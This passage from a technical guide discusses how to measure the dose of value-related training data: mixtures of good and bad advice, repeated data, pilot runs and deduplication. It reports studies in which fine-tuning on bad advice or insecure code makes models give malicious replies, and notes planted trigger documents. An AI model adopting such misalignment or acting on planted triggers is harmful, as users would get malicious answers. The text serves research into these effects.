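
Some value data may be more like a trigger, in that a fixed number of documents might work at any scale. The fictional shipping world in Baines and colleagues' experiment appears nowhere else in a model's training data, so ordinary text can't directly contradict documents about it. Documents about honesty in general, by contrast, compete with a lot of other text. This is only a conjecture, but a team could test it by adding different amounts of web text to both kinds of documents.

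### Mixtures of good and bad advice

The most direct evidence on shares and values comes from fine-tuning on mixtures of good and bad answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers, varied the share of bad answers, and counted malicious or unethical replies to 44 test questions. Misalignment appeared at a 25% share when the bad answers were subtly wrong health advice, but required 75% when they were insecure code.

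These thresholds depend partly on the test. Wang and colleagues also monitored a pattern of activity inside the model that they call the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it can make the model misaligned. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The researchers caution that 25% is not a lower bound.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) also used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. Its bad answers on finance and law were either obviously or subtly wrong. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies to questions on other subjects.

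| Bad share | Bad examples | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 600 to 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 4,500 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 5,400 | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 | 0 |

Ouyang and colleagues warn in their conclusion that safety drops dramatically when just 10% of the data is wrong. Their alignment results don't support this, since no model trained on data that was at most 50% bad gave a harmful reply on this test. Their health results are identical to the finance results in every row, presumably because of a copying error, so they can't confirm or contradict Wang and colleagues' 25% figure.

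These figures suggest a model can tolerate a lot of bad advice, but Paulo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad advice alone, using Wang and colleagues' datasets. With all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of the model's replies were misaligned. With a random 5% of them, or 295 examples, the rate was slightly higher. With 1%, or 59 examples, there was little misalignment. The rate also depended on which 5% they used. It was about 20% with one selection and up to 60% with another.

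About 300 bad examples on their own were thus enough to make one model badly misaligned. Wang and colleagues' 5% mixture also contained 300 bad examples, but it had 5,700 good ones too, and the misalignment score was 0%. The models, subjects and graders differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large. The obvious explanation is that good answers to the same kind of question counteract bad ones. In the runs without good advice, using 20 times as many bad examples made almost no difference. Both findings support using the share rather than the count, as long as there are enough bad examples to have an effect.

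The minimum may be a number of training steps rather than a number of examples. Paulo and colleagues used batches of 16 examples and raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. If they kept those settings for the smallest run, its 59 examples gave only four steps, and training ended before the learning rate reached its full value. The 295 examples gave 19 steps. When the researchers repeated the most influential 1% of examples to match the number of steps in the full run, most of the misalignment came back.

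### A design that separates share from count

When the total is fixed at 6,000 examples, a 25% share of bad advice means 1,500 bad examples and 4,500 good ones. Moving to 75% triples the bad examples and removes two-thirds of the good ones. If misalignment appears somewhere in between, the cause may be the amount of bad advice, the shortage of good advice, or the ratio between them. Testing more shares at the same total would locate the threshold more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of these explains it.

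Separating share from count takes at least four runs, with two shares at each of two counts.

| | 25% bad | 75% bad |
|---|---|---|
| **1,500 bad examples** | 4,500 good, 6,000 in total | 500 good, 2,000 in total |
| **4,500 bad examples** | 13,500 good, 18,000 in total | 1,500 good, 6,000 in total |

Experiments with a fixed total cover only the top left and bottom right cells. The other two cells show which quantity matters. The results will differ only between columns if only the share matters, and only between rows if only the count matters.

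Real results will probably be less tidy. Suppose the misalignment rates are 5% and 28% in the top row and 8% and 35% in the bottom row. Raising the share adds 23 points at the lower count and 27 at the higher one, an average of 25. Raising the count adds 3 points at the lower share and 7 at the higher one, an average of 5. A team that kept the total fixed would have seen misalignment rise from 5% to 35%, but could not have known that the share accounted for 25 of those 30 points.

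A weakness of this design is that changing either the count or the share of bad answers alone necessarily changes the total number of examples, because the total equals the count divided by the share. The largest run here has nine times as many examples as the smallest, and nine times as many steps if the batch size stays the same. A team can make the totals equal by adding unrelated examples, such as recipes or translations, until every run has 18,000. The run with 1,500 bad and 4,500 good answers would then also contain 12,000 unrelated examples. The bad answers would still be 25% of the advice, but only 8% of all the examples.

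To find out which share matters, the team can compare that run with the one on the original 6,000 examples. If the misalignment rate stays the same, unrelated data doesn't dilute the effect, and the team should report the dose as a count together with the ratio of bad advice to good. If the rate falls, the share of the whole mixture matters too, although the position of the advice within the longer run could also contribute. The team should therefore shuffle the examples thoroughly and repeat the run with different seeds. Souly and colleagues made this comparison for a triggered behaviour in a fine-tuning experiment and found almost no dilution, but nobody seems to have made it for broad misalignment.

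With more than two totals, a team can draw a full dose-response curve for each one, plot all the curves against the share and then against the count, and see in which plot they overlap. In pretraining this would take a lot of compute, because changing the share tenfold at a fixed count means changing the length of the run tenfold. Starting from a partly trained model, as Souly and colleagues did for language switching, makes it practical.

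The design also needs a lot of distinct text. The cell with 18,000 examples requires 13,500 good answers, and Wang and colleagues wrote only 6,000 questions per subject. Repeating answers to make up the difference would change the number of repetitions as well as the share or the count.

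## Account for repeated data

Value data is scarce compared with the size of the training runs it goes into, so researchers often train on the same text several times. This raises the token count without adding new text. Plotting results against tokens seen therefore gives the tenth pass over a story the same weight as the first pass over a new one. Effective tokens correct for this by converting partly repeated data into the number of fresh tokens that would help as much.

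Nearly all measurements of effective tokens are based on loss on unseen text. Some fine-tuning studies measure reasoning instead, and a few measure model values. Their results don't all agree.

### Why a repeat teaches less

Each pass over a text changes a model less than the one before, because training adjusts the model in proportion to its error, and each pass raises the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training raises its score for that token in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p is 1%, 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.05 when p is 95%.

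Repetition also changes what the remaining error consists of. In early readings of the food charity article, the model can learn patterns that recur elsewhere, such as how an assistant turns down a request from a director. By the tenth reading, more of the error is in details that occur nowhere else, like the figure of 4,000 meals, and learning those lowers the loss only on this article. Repeats become less useful gradually, because one gradient step changes a model only slightly and leaves most of a text unlearned.

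Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the decline with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One of their largest models read 44 billion tokens four times. Its validation loss, the loss on text held out from training, was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion tokens once. The researchers assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the value of R repeats, after a first reading of U distinct tokens, gives approximately:

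Effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

The constant R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose value. After 15 repeats, the repeated tokens are worth 63% of fresh ones on average. The text's total value can't exceed 16 × U, however often the model reads it.

A year earlier, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, had found that repeated data can make a model worse. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were fresh and 10% were drawn repeatedly from a small subset. For an 800-million-parameter model, repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times did the most damage, raising its loss on ordinary text nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. Repeating a larger subset a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny subset many more times.

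Hernandez and colleagues suspect that, in the middle range, the model can memorise the subset but uses much of its capacity to do so. A larger subset is presumably too big to memorise, and a tiny one needs little capacity. The damage peaked as the loss on the repeated text approached zero, so researchers can treat this as a warning sign.

The same experiments show that average loss can understate the harm to a particular behaviour. With 3% repeated data, the worst damage to loss on ordinary text was equivalent to making the model 15% smaller, while the damage on a test of copying a paragraph was equivalent to making the model up to three times smaller.

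*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with current methods and again finds that a moderate number of repeats does the most harm. When repeated documents took up 10% of the compute, a 344-million-parameter model at the worst repeat count did no better than a model trained with 67% of the compute and no repeats.

A value dataset inside a pretraining mixture has the same structure, a small subset that repeats among mostly fresh text, but its share is usually closer to 1% than 10%. The smaller share should make repetition much less harmful. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) fitted a formula for the harm from repeating part of the data up to 32 times. If the formula holds at such small shares, cutting the share tenfold at the same number of repeats cuts the harm about 13-fold.

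### A mixing law that includes repeats

In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments the whole dataset repeated. In value training, often only the value data repeats and the ordinary text stays fresh. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Their scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, web pages about mathematics, scientific papers, and the best-rated part of a web crawl. The number of times the model reads the scarce text is:

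r = h × D_total / D_target

Here h is the scarce source's share of the mixture, D_total is the number of tokens in the run, and D_target is the number of distinct tokens in the scarce source. (The mixing laws in the previous section used r for a share. Here r is a number of readings, the same quantity as e in the formula for tokens seen.) The scarce source then supplies:

Effective target tokens = D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

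This is Muennighoff and colleagues' formula with r − 1 for the number of repeats and r₁ for the constant.

Suppose a team has 5 million distinct tokens of stories about honest AI assistants and makes them 1% of a 5-billion-token run. That share is 50 million tokens, so the model trains on each story 10 times. With an illustrative r₁ of 15, exp(−9/15) is 0.549, and the effective dose is 5 million × (1 + 15 × 0.451), or 38.8 million tokens. The table shows the effective dose if the model trained on the same stories a different number of times.

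| Readings | Tokens seen | Effective tokens | Worth of the last reading, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 5.0 million | 100% |
| 2 | 10 million | 9.8 million | 97% |
| 4 | 20 million | 18.6 million | 85% |
| 10 | 50 million | 38.8 million | 57% |
| 20 | 100 million | 58.9 million | 29% |
| 50 | 250 million | 77.1 million | 4% |
| 100 | 500 million | 79.9 million | 0.1% |

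The correction is small for a few epochs. The 190 million tokens that Baines and colleagues presented over four epochs are equivalent to about 177 million fresh ones. At ten readings, the result depends considerably on r₁. The 50 million tokens in the example would be equivalent to 25.9 million fresh ones if r₁ were 5 and 43.9 million if it were 30. An effective dose therefore means little without the r₁ used to calculate it, and it can't replace a record of the distinct tokens and the number of readings.

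Friedrich and colleagues' two highest doses of unsafe images repeated the 1.2% dose about four and eight times, so they offer a rough test of whether repeats explain a plateau. With an r₁ of 15, the effective doses are about 4.6% and 7.9%, down from 5% and 9.6%. These are still far apart, so the nearly flat stretch between them remains. Repeats would have to lose value much faster than this to account for the plateau. That is possible, since this r₁ comes from text and may not hold for images.

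To predict loss, Sedova and colleagues combine the effective target tokens with the ordinary text:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × effective target tokens

Loss = E + A / D_eff^α + γ × h

The loss is measured on unseen text from the scarce source. τ is how much a target token is worth relative to an ordinary one, γ is a penalty that rises with the target share, and E, A and α are fitted constants as before. The ordinary text never repeats, so its contribution keeps growing after repeating the scarce text stops helping.

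In these runs, the best number of readings rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far above the four that many teams treat as a ceiling. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the steady supply of fresh ordinary text, which delays overfitting, where a model improves on its training text but gets worse on other text. In a test with two scarce sources, the best number for the smallest datasets was about 30.

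The researchers fitted their law to the first half of each training run and tested it on the second half. They compared it with a version that counts every repeat as new data. The scores below are weighted R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and heavily repeated data gets more weight.

| Scarce source | Law with repeats | Law that ignores repeats |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 |
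| Best-rated web text | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The difference matters more when a team uses the law to choose a mixture. Using the law that accounts for repeats would have wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, while using the law that ignores them would have wasted 88%. For a model larger than any used in the fit, the advantage in predicting loss nearly disappears, at 0.65 against 0.59 for German and 0.73 against 0.71 for mathematics.

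Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating excellent text with adding good text. After 30 billion tokens, models trained on web pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile of quality reached a loss of 2.33, while models trained repeatedly on the top 1% reached 2.80. If values respond to training data the way loss does, a team that has already repeated its best stories many times would do better to add some weaker ones.

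### When repeats do harm

The effective-token formula cannot predict that repetition will raise the loss, because rereading text may add very few effective tokens but never reduces their total. In practice, the loss can rise. Chai and Xiong's results allow some repeated runs to be compared with a single epoch on the same amount of distinct text, and about a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss. Sedova and colleagues' law has the same limitation. At a fixed share, a longer run always adds effective tokens and so lowers the predicted loss, but their measured curves rise once the model has read the scarce text too often.

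Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, deal with this by adding a penalty. The simplest version of their law is:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of tokens the model reads, U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and P is a fitted constant. Repeats help by increasing D and hurt through the last term. The penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller for bigger datasets.

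Lovelace and colleagues tested a more detailed version of the law by training the models that it and other laws predicted would be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and the larger of two compute budgets, Muennighoff and colleagues' law predicted that a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs would be best. That model reached a perplexity of 19.34. The new law predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model reached 17.73.

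The harm also depends on training settings unrelated to the data. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, reduced P by about 70% when the researchers made it ten times stronger than usual. So two teams could repeat the same value data equally often and see quite different amounts of harm.

Chai and Xiong avoid assuming a formula for the worth of a repeat. They compare each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text, and find the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss. If that amount is U_eq, the worth of a repeated token is:

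η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. The average worth of all the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. These figures come from runs that repeated the whole dataset, so they don't conflict with the higher limit of 15 to 20 passes over a scarce source mixed with fresh text.

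A larger model may need fewer epochs if the dataset doesn't grow with it. When every model trained on the same billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4. Value datasets rarely grow with the model, so an epoch count chosen on a small model may be too high for a large one.

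The order of the repeats matters even when each item is repeated the same number of times. Chai and Xiong divided their data into chunks and compared training on each chunk several times in a row with going through the whole dataset several times. Repeating each chunk in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the chunks within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. Souly and colleagues' planted documents also had less effect when many were packed into the same batch. A team that repeats value data should spread the repeats over the run.

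The formula for η works for any response, including a score for honesty. Suppose a model trained ten times on the same 5 million tokens of stories gets the same honesty score as one trained once on 25 million fresh tokens. Then η is (25 − 5) / (50 − 5), or 0.44. The earlier example, based on loss, gave 38.8 million effective tokens, which implies an η of 0.75, so using that figure for honesty would overstate the dose. The comparison requires 25 million tokens of fresh stories, but a team only has to make it once for each kind of data and model.

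### Repetition mismatch in pilot runs

When value data is limited, a small pilot run repeats it fewer times than the full run does. A pilot for the 5-billion-token run might have 500 million tokens. At a 1% share, it would include 5 million tokens of stories, and the model would train on each story once instead of ten times. Because stories lose value with repetition, a high share looks better in the pilot than it would in the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a main reason why mixtures chosen in small experiments fail at scale.

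Their remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset by the same factor as the run. If the team keeps a random tenth of its stories, or 500,000 tokens, a 1% share of the pilot again means ten readings. The factor cancels out of r = h × D_total / D_target, so this works for any share.

Zhou and colleagues mixed web text with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on unseen WikiText. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 85% web text and 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes through WikiText. They then tried to find this mixture with pilots of 232 million tokens, a sixteenth of the full run. The error is the difference between the web share chosen from a pilot and the best share, 85%.

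| Model with 1.17 billion parameters | Error of an ordinary pilot | Error of a subsampled pilot |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| PubMed (biomedical abstracts) | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The best share of web text was 85%, so the ordinary pilot's error of 0.85 means that it recommended no web text at all. Training on WikiText alone took two passes over the dataset in the pilot, but would have taken 32 in the full run.

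A team can also correct the mismatch without subsampling, by running ordinary pilots of two different lengths and extrapolating the trend in the best number of readings. For the same model and WikiText, this gave an error of 0.09, but the two pilots used 19% of the full run's tokens, compared with 6% for subsampling. The main benefit of subsampling is therefore that it needs fewer tokens.

Subsampling failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. Its error on WikiText was 0.55, against 0.25 for the ordinary pilot. This model did best with about 24 readings in the full run, and a sixteenth of the dataset left it with too little distinct text to learn from. Value datasets could cause the same problem for larger models because they are so small. A sixteenth of a 5-million-token dataset is about 310,000 tokens, or roughly 600 documents of 500 tokens each.

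A pilot can't match the full run in everything. The table compares three possible pilots for the 5-billion-token run.

| | Tokens in the run | Distinct value tokens | Share | Readings | Value tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 5 billion | 5 million | 1% | 10 | 50 million |
| Ordinary pilot | 500 million | 5 million | 1% | 1 | 5 million |
| Subsampled pilot | 500 million | 0.5 million | 1% | 10 | 5 million |
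| High-share pilot | 500 million | 5 million | 10% | 10 | 50 million |

The subsampled pilot keeps the share and the number of readings but has only a tenth of the documents. It is a sensible choice if the response depends on the share. If the response depends on the number of documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments with trigger phrases, the subsampled pilot will understate the effect and the high-share pilot will be closer. A team that doesn't know which applies could run both, and similar results would mean that the choice hardly matters.

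### Many epochs in fine-tuning

The results so far concern loss in pretraining. In fine-tuning, repeats can be much more useful than those results suggest, at least for reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares training runs of equal length. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on three maths and science tests after 128 epochs on 400 worked solutions than after one epoch on 51,200. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, with their constant of 15, the 400 solutions could never be worth more than 6,400 distinct ones, however often they were repeated.

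Most of the gain from repetition came by eight epochs. Olmo's average score was 17% after one epoch on the largest dataset, 37% after eight epochs on an eighth of it, and 39% after 16 epochs on a sixteenth. Further repetition added almost nothing, because by then the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% with eight epochs and fell to 12% with 128. Olmo's validation loss rose as its scores improved, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have missed most of the benefit.

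Part of the improvement came from Olmo learning to finish its answers within the length limit. After one epoch it completed only 24% of them, and unfinished answers count as wrong. After 32 epochs it completed about 89%. Training on solutions with wrong answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Both findings suggest that repetition mainly reinforced a way of working that the model was already capable of, although the paper leaves the cause open. If fine-tuning on values also brings out behavior that a model is already capable of, training for many epochs on a small dataset might work well there too.

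*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives reasons for caution about repeated data. On its four business tasks, validation loss was lowest after about two epochs. When the total number of examples read was the same, training on 10,000 distinct examples gave a lower loss than training on 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The model's work on the trained task, as graded by another model, held steady or improved through eight epochs, but its ability to follow other instructions often declined. In one case, the score on a general instruction-following test fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight.

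Both papers found that validation loss was a poor guide to performance on the trained task, but they differ on side effects. The reasoning paper found that many epochs on 200 examples did less damage to general knowledge than one epoch on a larger set. The papers may differ because the same training can affect scores on knowledge and instruction-following tests differently. A values experiment with many epochs should therefore test conduct that the data doesn't cover, as well as the value the data is meant to teach.

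There is better evidence on how the length of training affects values than on how repetition does. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on a single pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code. They saved checkpoints during training and tested each one for skill at the coding task and for misalignment on unrelated prompts.

In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last version without measurable misalignment had already learned 93% of the task on average. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level at step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples. The remaining steps added little skill but a lot of misalignment. The same dose was therefore near the top of the dose-response curve for skill and at the bottom of the curve for misalignment.

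This evidence is limited because only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a version as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, so they could have missed small effects.

Stopping early helped much less when the training data was closer to the tested behaviour. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. On average, misalignment appeared when they had learned 39% of the task, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of its skill. A training length that is safe for insecure code may be too long for bad medical advice.

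The size of the gradient steps matters as well as their number. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code with 3% of the default learning rate, the setting that scales every step. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. Models given the same dose in tokens, examples and epochs can therefore respond very differently, so researchers who compare doses need to report the learning rate too.

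## Find duplicates and near-duplicates

The formula for effective tokens uses the number of distinct tokens in a dataset, which depends on which texts count as copies. This is easy to decide when a program reads the same file ten times, but much harder when a language model has written 10,000 stories from a few dozen prompts, because almost no two will be identical and many will tell nearly the same story.

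Developers usually search for identical strings first, then for documents that share many word sequences, and sometimes for documents with similar meanings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies, then finds likely near-copies with a fast method called MinHash. It checks each likely pair with a slower comparison based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

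### Identical strings

A hash function converts a text into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. A program can therefore remove exact copies by keeping one document per code, without comparing documents in pairs. Researchers don't have to set a similarity threshold, but they do have to choose which parts of an example to hash. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for fine-tuning data, hashes a chat's instruction and reply together. If it hashed only the instruction, ten different replies to the same dilemma would count as copies.

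Copies can also sit inside longer documents. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) describes a program that finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one document. The program sorts every position in the dataset alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other. In C4, a large collection of web pages, 7.18% of the tokens belonged to such passages, and one 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times. A 50-token threshold misses two identical 40-token replies, but a much lower one would start deleting stock phrases.

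Matching whole documents exactly misses copies that differ by even one word. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares methods on 13,197 real user prompts. Exact matching identified 5.81% of the prompts as duplicates, and MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.9 identified 31.32%.

### Overlapping word sequences

MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two documents have in common. Take two invented sentences:

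- The assistant told the director that the draft counts 4,000 meals twice.
- The assistant told the director that the report counts 4,000 meals twice.

Each sentence has 12 words and so contains 10 sequences of three words. The changed word falls in three of them, which leaves seven that both sentences share. Together the sentences contain 13 different sequences, so their Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or 0.54.

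Calculating it directly is easy for one pair, but 10,000 documents form about 50 million pairs. MinHash saves work by giving each document a short signature. A hash function assigns every sequence a fixed but effectively random number, and the signature records only the lowest number in the document. The two sentences get the same lowest number if the lowest-numbered of their 13 sequences is one of the seven they share, which has a probability of 7/13. The program repeats this with other hash functions and counts how often the lowest numbers match. The numbers below are invented.

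| Hash function | Lowest number in the first sentence | Lowest number in the second | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (told the director) | 4 (told the director) | Yes |
| 2 | 11 (the draft counts) | 15 (director that the) | No |
| 3 | 7 (4,000 meals twice) | 7 (4,000 meals twice) | Yes |
| 4 | 9 (the assistant told) | 2 (report counts 4,000) | No |

Two of the four agree, so the estimate is 0.50. More hash functions would bring it closer to 0.54.

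Programs sort the signatures into buckets to avoid comparing every pair. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 112 hash functions in 14 buckets of eight. They counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agreed in at least one bucket, which has probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴ for documents with similarity s. Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20, then kept only matches with an edit similarity above 0.8.

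| Similarity | Chance of a match with 14 buckets of 8 | Chance of a match with 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Nearly 100% |

Both settings have a nominal threshold of about 0.75, but they give quite different results for pairs with a similarity of 0.70, so a report that gives only the threshold is incomplete. Similarity also depends on the length of the word sequences. Penedo and colleagues used sequences of five words instead of three, which would reduce the similarity of the two sentences to 3/13, or 0.23. In an 800-word article, the same one-word change would leave a similarity of 0.99, so MinHash is much better at finding near-copies of long articles than of short chats.

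Matches can also form chains. If document A matches B and B matches C, Penedo and colleagues group all three and keep only one, even if A and C don't match. Among many retellings of one story, a long chain could join texts with little in common.

MinHash misses paraphrases, so *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to verify claims, adds a comparison of meaning. MinHash can also wrongly flag texts as duplicates. *Fine-T2I* (2026) avoids it for prompts written by language models, since prompts with the same template can differ in a critical detail. In value data, that detail may be the value judgement. Suppose two chats about the food charity are identical until the last sentence, where one assistant insists on correcting the figure and the other leaves it alone. Deduplicating with MinHash would probably delete one of them, although they teach opposite lessons.

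### Similar meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) embedded each document with a small language model and sorted the embeddings into 11,000 clusters. They compared documents only within a cluster, because comparing every pair would take too long. When the similarity between documents exceeded a chosen threshold, they kept the one furthest from the cluster's centre and removed the rest. This catches paraphrases and texts generated from a template, but it misses similar documents that land in different clusters.

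The method does not determine the right similarity threshold. Abbas and colleagues chose the dataset size they wanted and adjusted the threshold to produce it. In a collection of 440 million images, there was no obvious gap between duplicates and everything else. The share of the data that remained was 80% at a threshold of 0.999, 63% at 0.93, 50% at 0.876 and 20% at 0.74.

Later work uses a range of thresholds. *Fine-T2I* uses 0.8, and *DecomposeRL* uses 0.70 within its training data. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which adapts a model to manufacturing text, uses a distance of 0.15, equivalent to a similarity of 0.85 if the distance is one minus the cosine. *CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the sharp cut-off with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, to avoid removing too many documents near the boundary. These figures aren't directly comparable because the embedding methods differ. *ManufactuBERT*,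 for instance, splits long documents into chunks and averages their embeddings. In a long story about values, averaging would dilute the one passage in which the character makes a decision.

Texts with high similarity aren't always duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to find training examples that resembled programming tests, then had a language model judge whether each pair posed the same task. Of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8, the model judged that between 60% and 85% posed the same task. A team could check a sample of its own matches this way before deleting anything.

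### When removing more stops helping

Early studies found few drawbacks to deduplication. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without its duplicates. After one epoch, they had the models generate text without a prompt. Long passages copied from the training data made up 1.9% of the tokens from the model trained on the original C4, and less than 0.2% from the models trained on deduplicated text. Removing duplicates did not generally harm perplexity, and sometimes improved it. Abbas and colleagues removed 20% of C4 by looking for text with similar meaning, and still matched the perplexity of a model trained on C4 after a word-based method had removed 4%.

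Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) found in *D4* that, even after MinHash, their web data contained dense clusters of near-identical pages, such as shoe advertisements generated from one template. They removed documents with nearly the same meaning, clustered the rest again, and discarded the most typical ones, keeping a quarter of the original data. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on this selection reached the baseline's perplexity in about 20% fewer steps. For a smaller model, two epochs on 20 billion selected tokens gave a perplexity of 16.10, better than the 16.27 from one epoch on 40 billion random tokens.

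Penedo and colleagues found that removing more duplicates doesn't always produce a better model. They first applied MinHash across all 96 snapshots of the web, taken over about ten years, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on a sample of this text did little better than models trained on text with no deduplication. In one of the oldest snapshots, the 10% of text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from cutting down huge groups of copies, and that removing small groups can do harm.

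Their result is a reason not to assume that the most distinct documents are the best. In generated value data, the stories that resemble no others may include those where the generator did not follow the prompt as intended. None of these studies measured values, so the best amount of deduplication for a values experiment is unknown.

Whether two documents count as duplicates may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which different documents would change a model's weights. In weak models, the directions for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated documents. In more capable models they were much more similar, so the translation acted more like a repeat. The same corpus may therefore contain fewer distinct documents for a large model than for a small one. Kazdan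 and colleagues could not directly test how much duplicates of this kind harm training, because the models they trained were too small for such duplicates to act like repeats. They used exact copies as a pessimistic substitute.

They also measured how similar each document is to its nearest neighbour as a corpus grows. In web text, this similarity rose predictably at first and then much faster. In a fully synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the size.

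### One corpus, three document counts

Synthetic value data is especially prone to near-duplicates, because researchers often generate thousands of texts from a few prompts. *SEA-Guard* (2026), on safety filters for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier evidence that synthetic safety data also repeats sentence structures. Safe examples are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a model can learn to classify by grammar instead of by harmfulness. *SEA-Guard* removed examples that a simple classifier could label confidently from vocabulary alone, which cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language.

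Corpus A from earlier has 10,000 chats of 500 tokens each, about 200 scenarios. Exact matching would probably find almost no copies. The table uses invented counts to show what a search by meaning might find. Its last column applies the effective-token formula with r₁ = 15, treating every near-copy as an exact repeat.

| Similarity threshold | Distinct chats | Tellings per distinct chat | Effective tokens |
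|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 5.0 million |
| 0.85 | 2,500 | 4 | 4.6 million |
| 0.75 | 160 | 62.5 | 1.3 million |

The same file contains 8,000 documents or 160, depending on how duplicates are counted. At a similarity threshold of 0.75, there are fewer distinct chats than scenarios, so the method must have merged some different situations, perhaps the charity's meals and a school's exam results. The effective token counts vary by a factor of four, compared with 50 for the document counts. They are also likely underestimates, since a retelling in new words probably teaches a model more than an exact repeat.

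There is no single correct count of distinct documents. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) points out that "duplicate" has different valid definitions, so a dataset with no duplicates under one definition can still contain some under another. A team that reports distinct documents should name the method, its settings and the embedding model, and give the count at two or three thresholds. If the dose-response curve has the same shape at each threshold, the choice of threshold hardly matters.

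### Deduplicate before or within each dose

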